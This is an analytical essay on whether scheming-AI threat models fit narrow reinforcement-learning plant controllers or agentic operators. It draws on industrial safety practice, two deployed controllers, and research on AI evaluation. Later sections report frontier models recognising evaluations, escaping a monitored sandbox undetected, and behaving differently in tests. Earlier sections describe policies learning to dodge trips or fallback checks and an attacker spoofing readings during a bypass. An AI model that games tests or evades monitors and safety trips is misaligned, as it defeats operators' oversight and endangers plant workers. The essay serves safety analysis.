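# Whether misaligned-AI threat models apply to narrow industrial controllers or only to agentic operators

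## Background: plant control, plant protection and misaligned AI

A threat model describes what might do harm, what it can reach, and what it would try to do. Much research on AI safety uses threat models in which the AI system itself causes the harm by pursuing something its makers did not intend, in the worst versions deliberately and in secret. Those threat models were developed around large general-purpose systems. Some industrial plants now run on far simpler learned software, while others are considering more complex software, and it isn't obvious that one threat model fits both. The answer affects the cost of a plant's safety equipment, because guarding against a component that might pick the worst moment to misbehave costs more than guarding against one that merely breaks.

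A *narrow controller* is a learned policy that maps a fixed set of plant measurements to a fixed set of plant settings and does nothing else. For example, it might read twenty temperatures and pressures every minute and set the positions of four valves. An *agentic operator* is a language-model agent, a program built on a model trained on very large amounts of text. It can read documents, use software tools and act on plant or business systems to pursue a goal someone has given it. For example, it could read last night's shift log, query the maintenance database and then change a temperature target.

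Regulators have begun to write about narrow controllers and agentic operators under the single heading of AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), covers AI in the computers and networks that run physical equipment. It names two risks in particular, process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Either can happen without anything resembling intent, but an adversary could also cause either one, and the two cases might look alike from the control room.

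### Control and protection in a heated vessel

A closed steel vessel might hold liquid that a steam coil must keep at 120 °C to make the product. A controller reads the temperature, pressure and level, and sets two valves, one for the steam and one for the cold liquid that feeds the vessel. The feed and the steam pressure vary, so the controller adjusts the valves all day. This is control, and it is all the vessel needs when nothing goes wrong.

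If the steam valve sticks open, an alarm sounds and an operator may catch the problem. If nobody does, a high-temperature trip shuts off the steam at 140 °C, using its own thermometer, logic and valve on the steam line. If the trip also fails, the pressure rises until it opens a spring-loaded relief valve on top of the vessel. The relief valve contains no computer. The trip and the relief valve are *protection layers*, independent means of preventing an accident when control fails. The trip's separate thermometer, logic and valve make up a *safety instrumented system*. Each time the vessel needs one of its layers is a *demand*, and engineers rate a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

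According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, control keeps a process inside its normal operating limits, while protection acts when the process strays towards or past its safe limits. HSE observes that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. It wants assessors to treat a failure of the control system as part of how an accident starts, and never to count the system as lowering the risk. A bad controller therefore does damage by increasing how often protection is needed. HSE also distinguishes trips, which react to a hazard that has begun, from interlocks, which block an action that might begin one, such as opening the steam valve on an empty vessel. A trip should normally stay tripped until a person resets it, while an interlock releases by itself once conditions are right. An interlock blocks the action whether it comes from a person or from the control system.

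Keeping protection separate from control reduces the chance that a single fault will impair both. Suppose the controller and the trip share one thermometer, which starts to read 20 degrees low. The controller then holds the liquid at 140 °C while the screen shows 120 °C. The trip should fire at 140 °C but won't until the liquid reaches 160 °C. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault has impaired both systems. HSE's list of things that can carry such a fault from one system to another includes sensors, wiring, logic, valves, power supplies, maintenance procedures and maintenance staff.

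Purdue University's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, give four tests a safeguard must pass to count as an independent layer. It must be designed for the hazard in question, work independently of the initiating cause and the other layers, reduce the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. In the slides' example, a distillation column's pressure controller malfunctions and drives a valve towards closed. The proposed safety instrumented system does not rely on that controller. It uses three pressure transmitters of its own, acts when any two of them agree, and shuts two valves in the fuel line to the column's heater, either of which is enough to remove the heat.

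A trip is idle nearly all the time, so a broken one looks the same as a working one until technicians test it. Testing or repairing a trip often requires a *bypass*, a temporary and deliberate disabling of the protection function. During the bypass, the vessel has one fewer layer of protection. HSE therefore asks for procedures on who may authorise an override, how the plant secures, records and reviews it, and what must happen before the protection goes back into service.

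On 28 August 2008, a heated tank called the residue treater exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight other people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), a principal cause was the intentional overriding of an interlock. The tank was used to destroy leftover methomyl, a pesticide, in solvent at about 135 °C, hot enough for the methomyl to break down as it arrived. In a cold tank, methomyl would build up and then react all at once, so the interlock kept the feed valve shut until the contents were hot.

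The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report describes the sequence. Bypassing the interlock required a password that the control-room operators did not have, but they bypassed it anyway during the startup, as some of them were used to doing. Programmers had also left a second interlock, on recirculation flow, bypassed. Feed went into a nearly empty, unheated tank for most of a day. The feed contained up to 40% methomyl, compared with a typical 22%, and the designers had sized the tank's relief system for a concentration of no more than 1% inside the tank. By the time the temperature passed 141 °C, it was rising more than two degrees a minute. An operator switched the tank to full cooling, but it burst a few minutes later.

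The interlock in that case guarded the feed, unlike the high-temperature trip on the imaginary vessel, and no learned software was involved. But the same computer system ran both the process controls and the safety interlocks, with a password between them. The relief system was separate, but it could not cope with a reaction at forty times the concentration its designers had planned for. The people who bypassed the interlock wanted to restart production, not cause an explosion, and the bypass had never hurt anyone before.

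### How a controller learns

In most plants, the controller on such a vessel is a PID controller, a fixed formula with three adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning replaces or supplements the formula with a policy, a rule that a computer has found by trial and error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a process much like the vessel. Given the current state of the process, here a temperature and a concentration, the policy selects an action, such as a high flow of coolant. The process then moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. In the paper's example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten, and one time in ten a disturbance leaves it unchanged. The policy therefore has to supply an action for every state the process might reach, which a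 fixed sequence of actions cannot do.

What makes one policy better than another is a number, the *reward*, which the designers compute at every step. (Bloor and colleagues follow the control engineers' habit of writing a cost to be made small, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

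Here *r* is the reward at step *t*, *N* is the number of steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the vessel a designer might choose

$$r_t = -(\theta_t-120)^2 - 0.1\,s_t$$

where θ is the measured temperature and *s* is how far open the steam valve stands, in per cent. A minute at 123 °C with the valve half open scores −9 − 5 = −14. The same minute at 120 °C scores −5. Since the total is what counts, a good policy will sometimes give up reward now for more later, for instance by opening the steam a little before a slug of cold feed has had its full effect.

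That formula has no term for danger. The temperature penalty grows smoothly from 361 at 139 °C, just below the trip point, to 441 at 141 °C, just above it. Designers can add a constraint, such as requiring the temperature to stay below a critical value with high probability, but Bloor and colleagues warn that the usual framework for constrained learning satisfies its constraints on average, which is typically not good enough for engineering. The policy also has no direct access to the temperature of the liquid, because θ is only the reading of one thermometer in one place.

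Training proceeds in *episodes*, each of which might be eight simulated hours of running the vessel from some starting condition. The algorithm records what the policy did in each state, what reward followed and where the process went next. It then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to larger total rewards more likely. This repeats for many thousands of episodes. The policy's actions are close to random at first, so many early episodes involve boiling the vessel dry or something as bad.

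*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running half-trained policies on production plants, on grounds of safety and cost. That leaves two options. Engineers can train a policy on a simulator, though the real process will differ from it in ways that are hard to foresee, or they can train it on records of how the real plant has run. The paper favours the records because good simulators are expensive and most processes don't have one.

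After training, engineers commonly freeze the policy and connect it to the plant, so its control rule stays the same during operation. Bloor and colleagues list several exceptions, including a controller for acidity in open algae ponds, which Gil and colleagues trained on data from a conventional controller and then retuned every day on the live process. A policy that keeps changing like this can drift from the version its engineers tested.

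Bloor and colleagues see a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. They expect learned policies to work best when they set targets for conventional controllers, which keep the process stable. HSE's guidance treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment. But that guidance is old, and according to a June 2007 note in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)*, nobody had updated it since Britain's major-hazard regime began.

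### Wrong goal, knowledge and concealment

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its designers and users intended. A narrow controller "pursues" a quantity only in the sense that training has shaped its policy so that its actions tend to make that quantity large. Suppose the designers wanted all of the liquid in the vessel at 120 °C, but the thermometer sits beside the cold feed inlet and the reward counted only the liquid there. If training found a policy that keeps the inlet at 120 °C by overheating everything else, the controller is misaligned because of an ordinary engineering mistake.

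AI researchers use *situational awareness* to mean a system's knowledge of what it is and how people train, test and oversee it, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Control-room engineers use a nearly identical phrase for an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing. A controller could model a vessel well enough to predict its temperature an hour ahead and still lack situational awareness in the AI researchers' sense, because nothing in it represents that it is a controller or that anyone is checking it.

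*Scheming* is the knowing and covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. The standard worry is that a system will behave well in tests so that it can act differently later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out demanding conditions that a system would have to meet to scheme, including situational awareness.

Arguments about misaligned controllers tend to conflate three claims: that the controller pursues the wrong thing, that it does so knowingly, and that it hides the fact. Scheming requires all three, but each can be true without the others. The policy with the badly placed thermometer pursues the wrong thing without knowledge or concealment. If the trip's thermometer were moved to the inlet as well, and every trip in training ended the episode with a heavy penalty, the policy might well learn to send in cold feed in short bursts, which cool the trip's thermometer while the rest of the liquid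 stays too hot. The vessel would then look safer than it is. This is concealment in effect, but trial and error could produce it without knowledge anywhere in the system. An agentic operator, by contrast, could knowingly disable an alarm to meet a production target and openly record what it did, and why, in the shift log.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Someone who discovers a wrong goal can correct the reward and retrain. If the behaviour also does not show up on the instruments, the plant needs an instrument that the controller cannot influence. A system with the knowledge to tell a test from real operation may pass every test anyone devises, which would undermine testing itself. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, and treating it as if it were causes a good deal of alarm and some complacency.

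### Planning for an adversary

Plant engineers already have a method for dealing with an intelligent adversary inside the control system. Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, began work on consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) in 2016. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, writes that the method began when the laboratory's researchers realised that they could never patch every weakness in the energy system's computers and that plants needed a physical backstop. The laboratory first tried CCE with the utility Florida Power and Light, and has since run more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites.

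CCE assumes that if a "skilled and determined adversary" targets a critical system, the adversary will get in (Idaho National Laboratory, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, 2021). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) requires analysts to assume that the adversary already has physical and network access, including every password and the control system itself. They must also assume that the adversary understands the equipment and the process well enough to do damage, and has the money, tools and engineering help to do it. The preface to Idaho National Laboratory's *Countering Cyber Sabotage* adds that such intruders have gone unnoticed and are preparing to use functions meant only for trusted operators.

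The analysis then runs through four phases. In *consequence prioritisation*, a team lists the physical events that would cripple the organisation, removes any that nobody could cause through computers, and scores the rest. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a power plant that lost its control system in a power cut. The backup oil pumps did not start, the steam turbine ran down without lubrication, and the damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. This was an accident, but an attacker could aim for the same result. The team rates such an event from 0 to 5 on the area affected, duration, breadth, confidence in the restored system, safety and cost, and weights the ratings by what the organisation cares about. The score does not account for how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. The turbine event scores 38 out of a possible 70.

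*System-of-systems analysis* means mapping everything the event depends on, including suppliers, contractors and maintenance routines, and looking for what Freeman and colleagues call unverified trust. For the heated vessel, that might be trust in the laptop technicians use to reprogram the trip.

In *consequence-based targeting*, the team plans the attack as an attacker would, working out what access it needs, which actions to take in what order, and what triggers it. The trigger can be a date, a signal or a state of the process. An attacker who wanted to burst the vessel could wait until a technician bypasses the trip for its regular test, then open the steam valve and make the operator's screen show a steady 120 °C. These events would coincide by accident only through bad luck, but an attacker can make them coincide deliberately.

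In the last phase, *mitigations and protections*, the team tries to make the event impossible to cause by computer. Where that can't be done, the team makes an attack easier to spot, interrupt or recover from. Freeman and colleagues illustrate prevention with a storage tank that has a computer-controlled pump. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the level gets too high, so an attacker can't overfill the tank by hacking. The vessel's equivalent would be a mechanical thermostat that closes the steam line without relying on software.

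The adversary in CCE is a person. An early paper on the method from Idaho National Laboratory describes the threat as "an intelligent human adversary", which is hard to account for because it adapts to the defence. The attackers' methods also fit only people. They read job advertisements to learn which brand of controller a company uses, buy the same model to take apart, and recruit insiders. CCE can leave out any estimate of intent only because it already assumes that the adversary intends to attack.

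If the learned policy replaces the adversary in the analysis, we no longer need to assume access, because the owner deliberately connected the policy to the valves. Controlling two valves is still far less access than having every password in the plant. It is harder to assume that the policy has the adversary's skill and determination, which leaves open whether the premise makes sense for a narrow controller or only for an agentic operator.

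## Recording what a controller can see, remember and change

Whether a learned policy could have anything like an attacker's skill or determination is easier to judge once someone has written down which signals it receives, what it can move, and how its makers trained it. Most of this is routine information that the plant's engineers already have or can ask the vendor for.

Working in this order has a precedent in safety engineering. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, the analyst names the losses to prevent, then maps what controls the process, through which valves and motors, using which sensors, and only then looks for dangerous actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI and gives its four kinds of unsafe action: failing to act when necessary, acting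 when unnecessary, acting at the wrong time, and acting for the wrong length of time. On the heated vessel, those could be leaving the steam on as the liquid passes 130 °C, opening the steam valve on an empty vessel, starting to cool ten minutes late, and stopping the cooling too soon.

Barrett and colleagues leave automated AI controllers out of scope, so their catalogue of causes doesn't transfer directly to a policy that sets valves, but the order of work does. None of the four faults depends on a motive, so an engineer can map what the controller can see, remember and change before anyone decides whether it could have a motive.

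### Seven things to write down

The inventory starts with the inputs, meaning every signal that reaches the policy, including signals nobody thinks of as measurements. A policy cannot respond to a difference that never shows up in its inputs. If the vessel's controller receives only temperature, pressure and level, a day with the trip in bypass looks to it like any other day. Suppose instead that a contractor has also connected a status signal that reads 1 during a bypass. If trips cost reward in the simulator, and the simulated bypasses switched them off, training could well produce a policy that runs the vessel hotter during a bypass. The policy would need no idea of what a trip is. (For an agentic operator this entry is much harder to complete, because its inputs include any document it can open.)

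A policy without memory responds to the same readings in the same way, or with the same odds, whatever happened earlier. A recurrent network carries forward a summary of earlier readings, so it can pick up patterns that no single reading contains, such as sensor noise too regular to come from a real plant. Such patterns could help a controller tell a test from real operation. Engineers also add memory in less obvious ways, such as feeding the policy the last ten readings or a count of running hours. The plant itself also stores the effects of past actions, since a tank that the policy heated an hour ago is still warm at the next temperature reading.

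The entry for actions should list each setting the policy can change, over what range and how often. Together, these limit the physical damage the policy can do and determine how long people have to step in. If the policy makes a decision every three minutes on a tank that takes hours to heat, an operator has time to notice a problem. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, offers an *AI Control Learning Service* that supports control periods as short as 0.01 seconds, which leaves an operator no time to step in between decisions.

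The training environment and the reward matter most for trip avoidance. If the simulator contained no trips, training cannot have rewarded the policy for avoiding one. If it did, the inventory should record how much a trip reduced the reward and whether it ended the episode.

How long test results stay valid depends on whether the controller keeps learning in operation. A controller that does can also learn from real trips, alarms and operators' habits.

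The record should list everything that can override the controller, from output limits to a person with a stop button. It should also include how the controller regains control of the plant, because the controller can learn different things from an automatic return than from a manual reset.

The last item in the inventory is whether the controller can affect anything that tests, logs or restrains it. It might do so through software, by writing to the log or changing an alarm setting. It might also do so through the process, as when bursts of cold feed cooled the trip's thermometer while the rest of the vessel overheated. A list of software permissions would not reveal influence through the process, so someone has to check the piping as well.

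### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan, from raw materials that include butadiene. Distillation columns separate the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators of one purification tower had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. To do this, they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its existing control system.

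In 2020 Yokogawa proposed trying a reinforcement learning algorithm there called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It came out of joint work with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology on a method first used to train robots. FKDPP learns a control strategy in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with a Yokogawa consultant. That is very few for reinforcement learning and may make training less likely to produce a strange strategy, though the interview doesn't give the length of a trial.

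The policy learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). They then tested it on past operating records, checking especially what it did when problems had occurred, and on live data, with veteran operators judging its instructions. For the next six months, operators read its suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves directly for 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustment in that time.

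ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system a year later. By then it had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years.

These are the companies' own accounts. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, which reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's user conference. Neither company has much reason to publicise problems. Still, the general claim of stable operation is believable, because a controller that regularly upset the column would be hard to keep in service for four years. That record is evidence about the conditions the tower has met, and little evidence of how the controller would handle a failed level sensor during a bypass if that combination has never occurred.

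Rule-based limits constrain the policy's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Sakura's summary was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But the off switch only helps if operators are willing to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Unfamiliar moves were to be expected, since the AI could adjust both valves at once and a person could not. But this unfamiliarity makes a bad move harder to recognise, and operators who feel they should phone first will be slower to stop one.

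### The heating network in Darmstadt

Researchers at the ETA Research Factory, a testbed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, have published much more about their controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a hot-water network with two combined heat and power units (which burn gas to make heat and electricity), a gas boiler, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A buffer tank, which the controller cannot operate directly, sits between these heat sources and the factory. The network should supply water at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

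Every 180 seconds the policy picks one of three settings for each of the four devices. The boiler and the two power units can each be off or set to one of two fixed temperature targets, and the storage tank can discharge, idle or charge. That makes 3⁴ = 81 joint actions, though a rule that the power units must run for at least three hours sometimes excludes some of them. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs the equipment, operates the pumps and valves and keeps its own temperature control, so the policy never operates them directly.

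The fallback, the old rule-based controller, is on the same computer. It takes over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C in production mode, or 40 to 85 °C in building mode, and the policy resumes once the temperature is back in range. Both that temperature and the operating mode are among the policy's inputs, so it receives everything that determines when the fallback takes over. Any decent controller of the network would need both inputs, but they also make it possible for the policy to learn in training exactly how to avoid triggering the fallback.

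Lademann and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator on seven-day episodes, long enough to include the weekly demand pattern. The reward combines the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for missing the target temperature, switching devices on, running the power units too briefly, and ending an episode. The penalty for ending an episode is relevant to trip avoidance.

In 90 simulated days, the policy ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rule-based controller, and the water fell short of its target temperature by 0.9 degrees, compared with 1.1. During three days on the real network, the policy cost slightly more than the rules, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the shortfall was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Its total reward was −297, compared with −95 for the rules. It did better only on carbon dioxide, and only slightly. The trial was short,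 and the runs began from different tank temperatures, which makes the reward totals hard to compare. The threefold difference in temperature shortfall is harder to explain by the starting conditions, and Lademann and colleagues attribute it to the simulator.

The simulator was built with reasonable care. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, had earlier reported that the simulator's totals over 24 hours were 13.3% too low for electricity and 11.6% too low for gas. After calibration for the later work, the errors were 6% and 5% over two days. Matching the energy totals evidently does not guarantee that a policy trained on the simulator will perform as well on the real equipment. People also fear that a scheming system would do well in testing and worse in operation, but here an imperfect model of some tanks and boilers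 is enough to explain that pattern.

The policy also behaved oddly, both in simulation and on the real network. It kept the storage tank in constant use, switching often between charging and discharging, and never turned on the second power unit. This steadied the network but made no use of changing electricity prices, which was much of the reason for having the tank. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes: the policy had no forecasts among its inputs, the reward may not have supported long-term savings enough, and the discount gave later rewards too little weight. The inventory includes all three, and someone without that information might have looked for a hidden purpose.

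### Both inventories compared

The table lists the published information about each controller. "Not public" means the published accounts omit a detail, although the owner may well know it.

| Entry | Yokkaichi butadiene tower | Darmstadt heating network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Include feed, temperature, amount of product and outdoor temperature; full list not public | Three temperatures per tank; heat demand; device states (on/off, charge/discharge); running time of the power units; production and heating modes; electricity demand; energy prices |
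| Memory | Not public | Running-time count among the inputs; whether the network is recurrent is not public |
| Actions and rate | Two valves; the policy's own interval is not public (operators acted about every 15 minutes) | Four devices with three settings each, 81 joint actions, every 180 seconds |
| Training and reward | Plant simulator; reward formula not public | Calibrated simulator, seven-day episodes; energy and maintenance costs plus penalties |
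| Learning in operation | No account of learning on the live plant; Yokogawa has revised the model using operating data | None; the researchers regard it as feasible future work |
| Overrides | Rule-based output limits, alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown, operators | Minimum running time; rule-based fallback outside the temperature limits, with automatic return |
| Reach over tests, logs and restraints | Write permissions not public | Separate monitoring script records every 60 seconds; whether it has its own sensors is not public |

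### Blanks that could change the answer

The list of inputs for the Yokkaichi tower comes partly from the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a document from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. It gives feed, temperature and amount of product only as examples, and it describes the stage when the policy advised and operators decided. When a policy moves from advice to direct control, an engineer might add a status signal, such as an "automatic control on" flag that indicates to the policy whether its outputs are moving real valves. If the flag never varied during training, the policy could not have learned to use it, but retraining on plant records could make that possible. The signals to ask about by name are trip status, bypass status, and anything that distinguishes a test or an advisory period from live control.

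Memory is a smaller gap and easier to close. Lademann and colleagues write their policy as a function of the current state, which suggests that the policy has no memory, but their training method also works with recurrent networks. An engineer who can't get a clear answer from a vendor can feed the controller two different histories that end in identical readings. If the outputs then differ, the controller is retaining information from earlier readings.

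Yokogawa's accounts of retraining are not quite consistent. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presents it as a strength that the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified. But in its case study, it describes a new version, revised using the plant's data on how the AI behaved, that started running in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa may be referring to different shutdowns, or using "model" in different senses. The case study also mentions further refinement and a new model under construction, with the current one as a backup.

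A controller can be frozen on the plant while learning continues elsewhere. The consultant in Chemical Processing's interview describes developing models on an offsite system and installing only a small program at the plant. Yokogawa's learning service, a separate product from the Yokkaichi installation, has a cloud training tool where customers build a simulator from their own recordings and use it to train a control model. If engineers go through last year's logs, keep the version with the fewest trips, and train its successor from there, they are selecting for few trips even if the reward doesn't include trips. That selection equally favors a version that only keeps trips from firing. The inventory should therefore record who retrains the policy, on what data, and how they choose which version to install.

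The most important thing to record is whether the controller can change its own restraints. The program at Yokkaichi exchanges data with the plant's control system through OPC, a standard interface for industrial software. Like the one at Institute, that control system contains interlocks, though it works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment, according to Yokogawa. If the program can write only to two valve settings, it cannot alter an interlock, however it was trained. If whoever set up the link gave it general write access to save time, the rule-based limits may be all that stops it from altering one, so it matters a great deal where those limits run. The owner can find out what access the program has by reading the link's permissions and then trying, from the controller's account, to write to something it shouldn't be able to change.

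The logging in Darmstadt looks better separated. The data files in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* keep the controller's own results apart from those of a monitoring script, which takes three samples for every decision the policy makes. A separate script is a good check on the controller's records, but a weaker check on the physical process if both read the same thermometers. Hot water settles in layers in these tanks, and Lademann and colleagues say that a few sensors cannot accurately measure the heat in a tank. The fallback acts on one reading from the middle of the buffer tank, and the policy's choices presumably affect how the water above and below that sensor is layered. Nothing suggests that the Darmstadt policy exploits this influence, but the entry for reach should include it, because no change to the software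 permissions would remove it.

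## Judging whether a controller could scheme

An inventory like the one for Darmstadt holds most of the facts needed to judge whether a controller could scheme, but the judgment also requires a list of conditions for scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives three: situational awareness, goals that reach beyond the training episode, and good performance in training specifically as a means to later power for itself or other AI systems. This definition is narrower than "knowing and covert pursuit of a misaligned goal". An agent that hid a fault from tonight's operator to hit tonight's production target would meet the broader definition but not Carlsmith's. His is still the one to start from, because it describes the case in which good test results stop being reassuring.

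### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith assumes that the system is goal-directed, meaning that it makes sense to describe it as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He warns that this assumption is not innocuous. A PID controller does not meet it, because it holds a temperature without planning, and whether a learned policy meets it is an open question.

Scheming requires *situational awareness*, because a system that has no concept of training cannot reason that good behaviour will get it through training. Carlsmith includes a rough understanding of how the wider world works in situational awareness.

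Carlsmith divides the knowledge relevant to scheming into general information, such as how machine learning works, and self-locating information, such as which model a system is, who is training it and when. He leaves open how much self-locating information scheming requires. A system that knew neither its name nor the date could in principle conclude that it will probably do better by scoring well now and gaining power later. An agent's ignorance of which plant it is running is therefore little reassurance to the owner. But that reasoning uses the ideas of training, a score and a later opportunity, so a system that knows little about itself would still need general knowledge to scheme.

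*Goals beyond the episode* are necessary for scheming because a system that cares about nothing after the episode has no reason to wait. An "episode" here is the period over which training directly pushes a system to care about consequences. Suppose engineers reward a system for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins in those ten minutes, or coins at any time, and both goals can earn the same reward. Training penalises the longer-term goal only when it leads the system to give up coins within the ten minutes to get more afterwards.

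The remaining condition is that the system aims at a good score *as a means to power*. A patient system might otherwise just pursue its goal directly. In the most common story, playing along protects the system's goals from modification, and those goals later gain enough power to make the effort worthwhile. Carlsmith finds neither step obvious. Training continues to adjust the system after it starts playing along, and may change its goals too. The extra reasoning is also a disadvantage, since a schemer must keep working out what it will gain from good behaviour and checking for chances to defect.

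Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better-than-human system that developers had trained on varied, long, real-world tasks with the standard methods of the time. He says the figure comes from his gut. It is also conditional on properties that are in dispute for a plant controller, so it is not a rate for learned software in general.

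### Arguing from inability

A competent schemer and a well-meaning system would behave alike under test, so good intentions are hard to demonstrate. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose demonstrating a lack of ability instead. They argue that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had at least basic situational awareness and also matched the most skilled people at stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. If so, evidence that a model lacks either ability is enough to rule out severe harm from scheming.

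Phuong and colleagues built 11 tests of situational awareness and 5 of stealth. The 2025 results were 3 passes on the situational awareness tests and 2 on the stealth tests, and they concluded that none of the frontier models they had tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

A model that passed all 16 tests would not necessarily be a schemer, but its developer would need some other reason to trust it. Treating failure as a sign that a model is harmless also assumes that the model tried to pass. A model could fail on purpose, but only if it recognised the test, so this is hardly a concern for a system with no awareness at all.

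For a model running a plant, a lack of situational awareness is better evidence that it couldn't scheme than poor results on the stealth tests, because it doesn't depend on how closely anyone is watching. Top-human stealth is a bar for causing severe harm despite a frontier AI developer's oversight. If a plant's only oversight is one operator glancing at a trend screen, much less stealth might be enough, so poor results on the stealth tests would offer little reassurance.

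Google has since built the argument into its release rules. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called its approach to misalignment risk exploratory. Five months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) included a defined capability level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model is below all the framework's capability levels, Google considers its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, Google must judge, before releasing it or putting it to high-risk internal use, either that safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an assessment of this kind for a current model. A plant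 owner who can't rely on a model lacking dangerous abilities has the same two options, but less access to the model.

### Frontier models at the end of 2026

The awareness half of the argument has become less convincing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

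The 96% figure shows that the model has the concept of an evaluation and applies it readily. But considering whether it is being tested is different from concluding that it is, and a model that considered this every time, in tests and real work alike, would score 100% without being able to tell them apart.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal states, and a judge scores whether treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for confusing wording about how common the awareness is, and for giving little to no estimate of how far, or in which direction, it moved the model's choices. *Like US models, Chinese AI is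 learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

The evidence on stealth is less one-sided. AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is some way short of top-human stealth, but the gap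 is closing, which weakens the stealth half of the argument for an owner who relies on it.

Recognising a test does not by itself make a model behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. So what a model believes about a test seems to matter more than whether it believes it is being tested.

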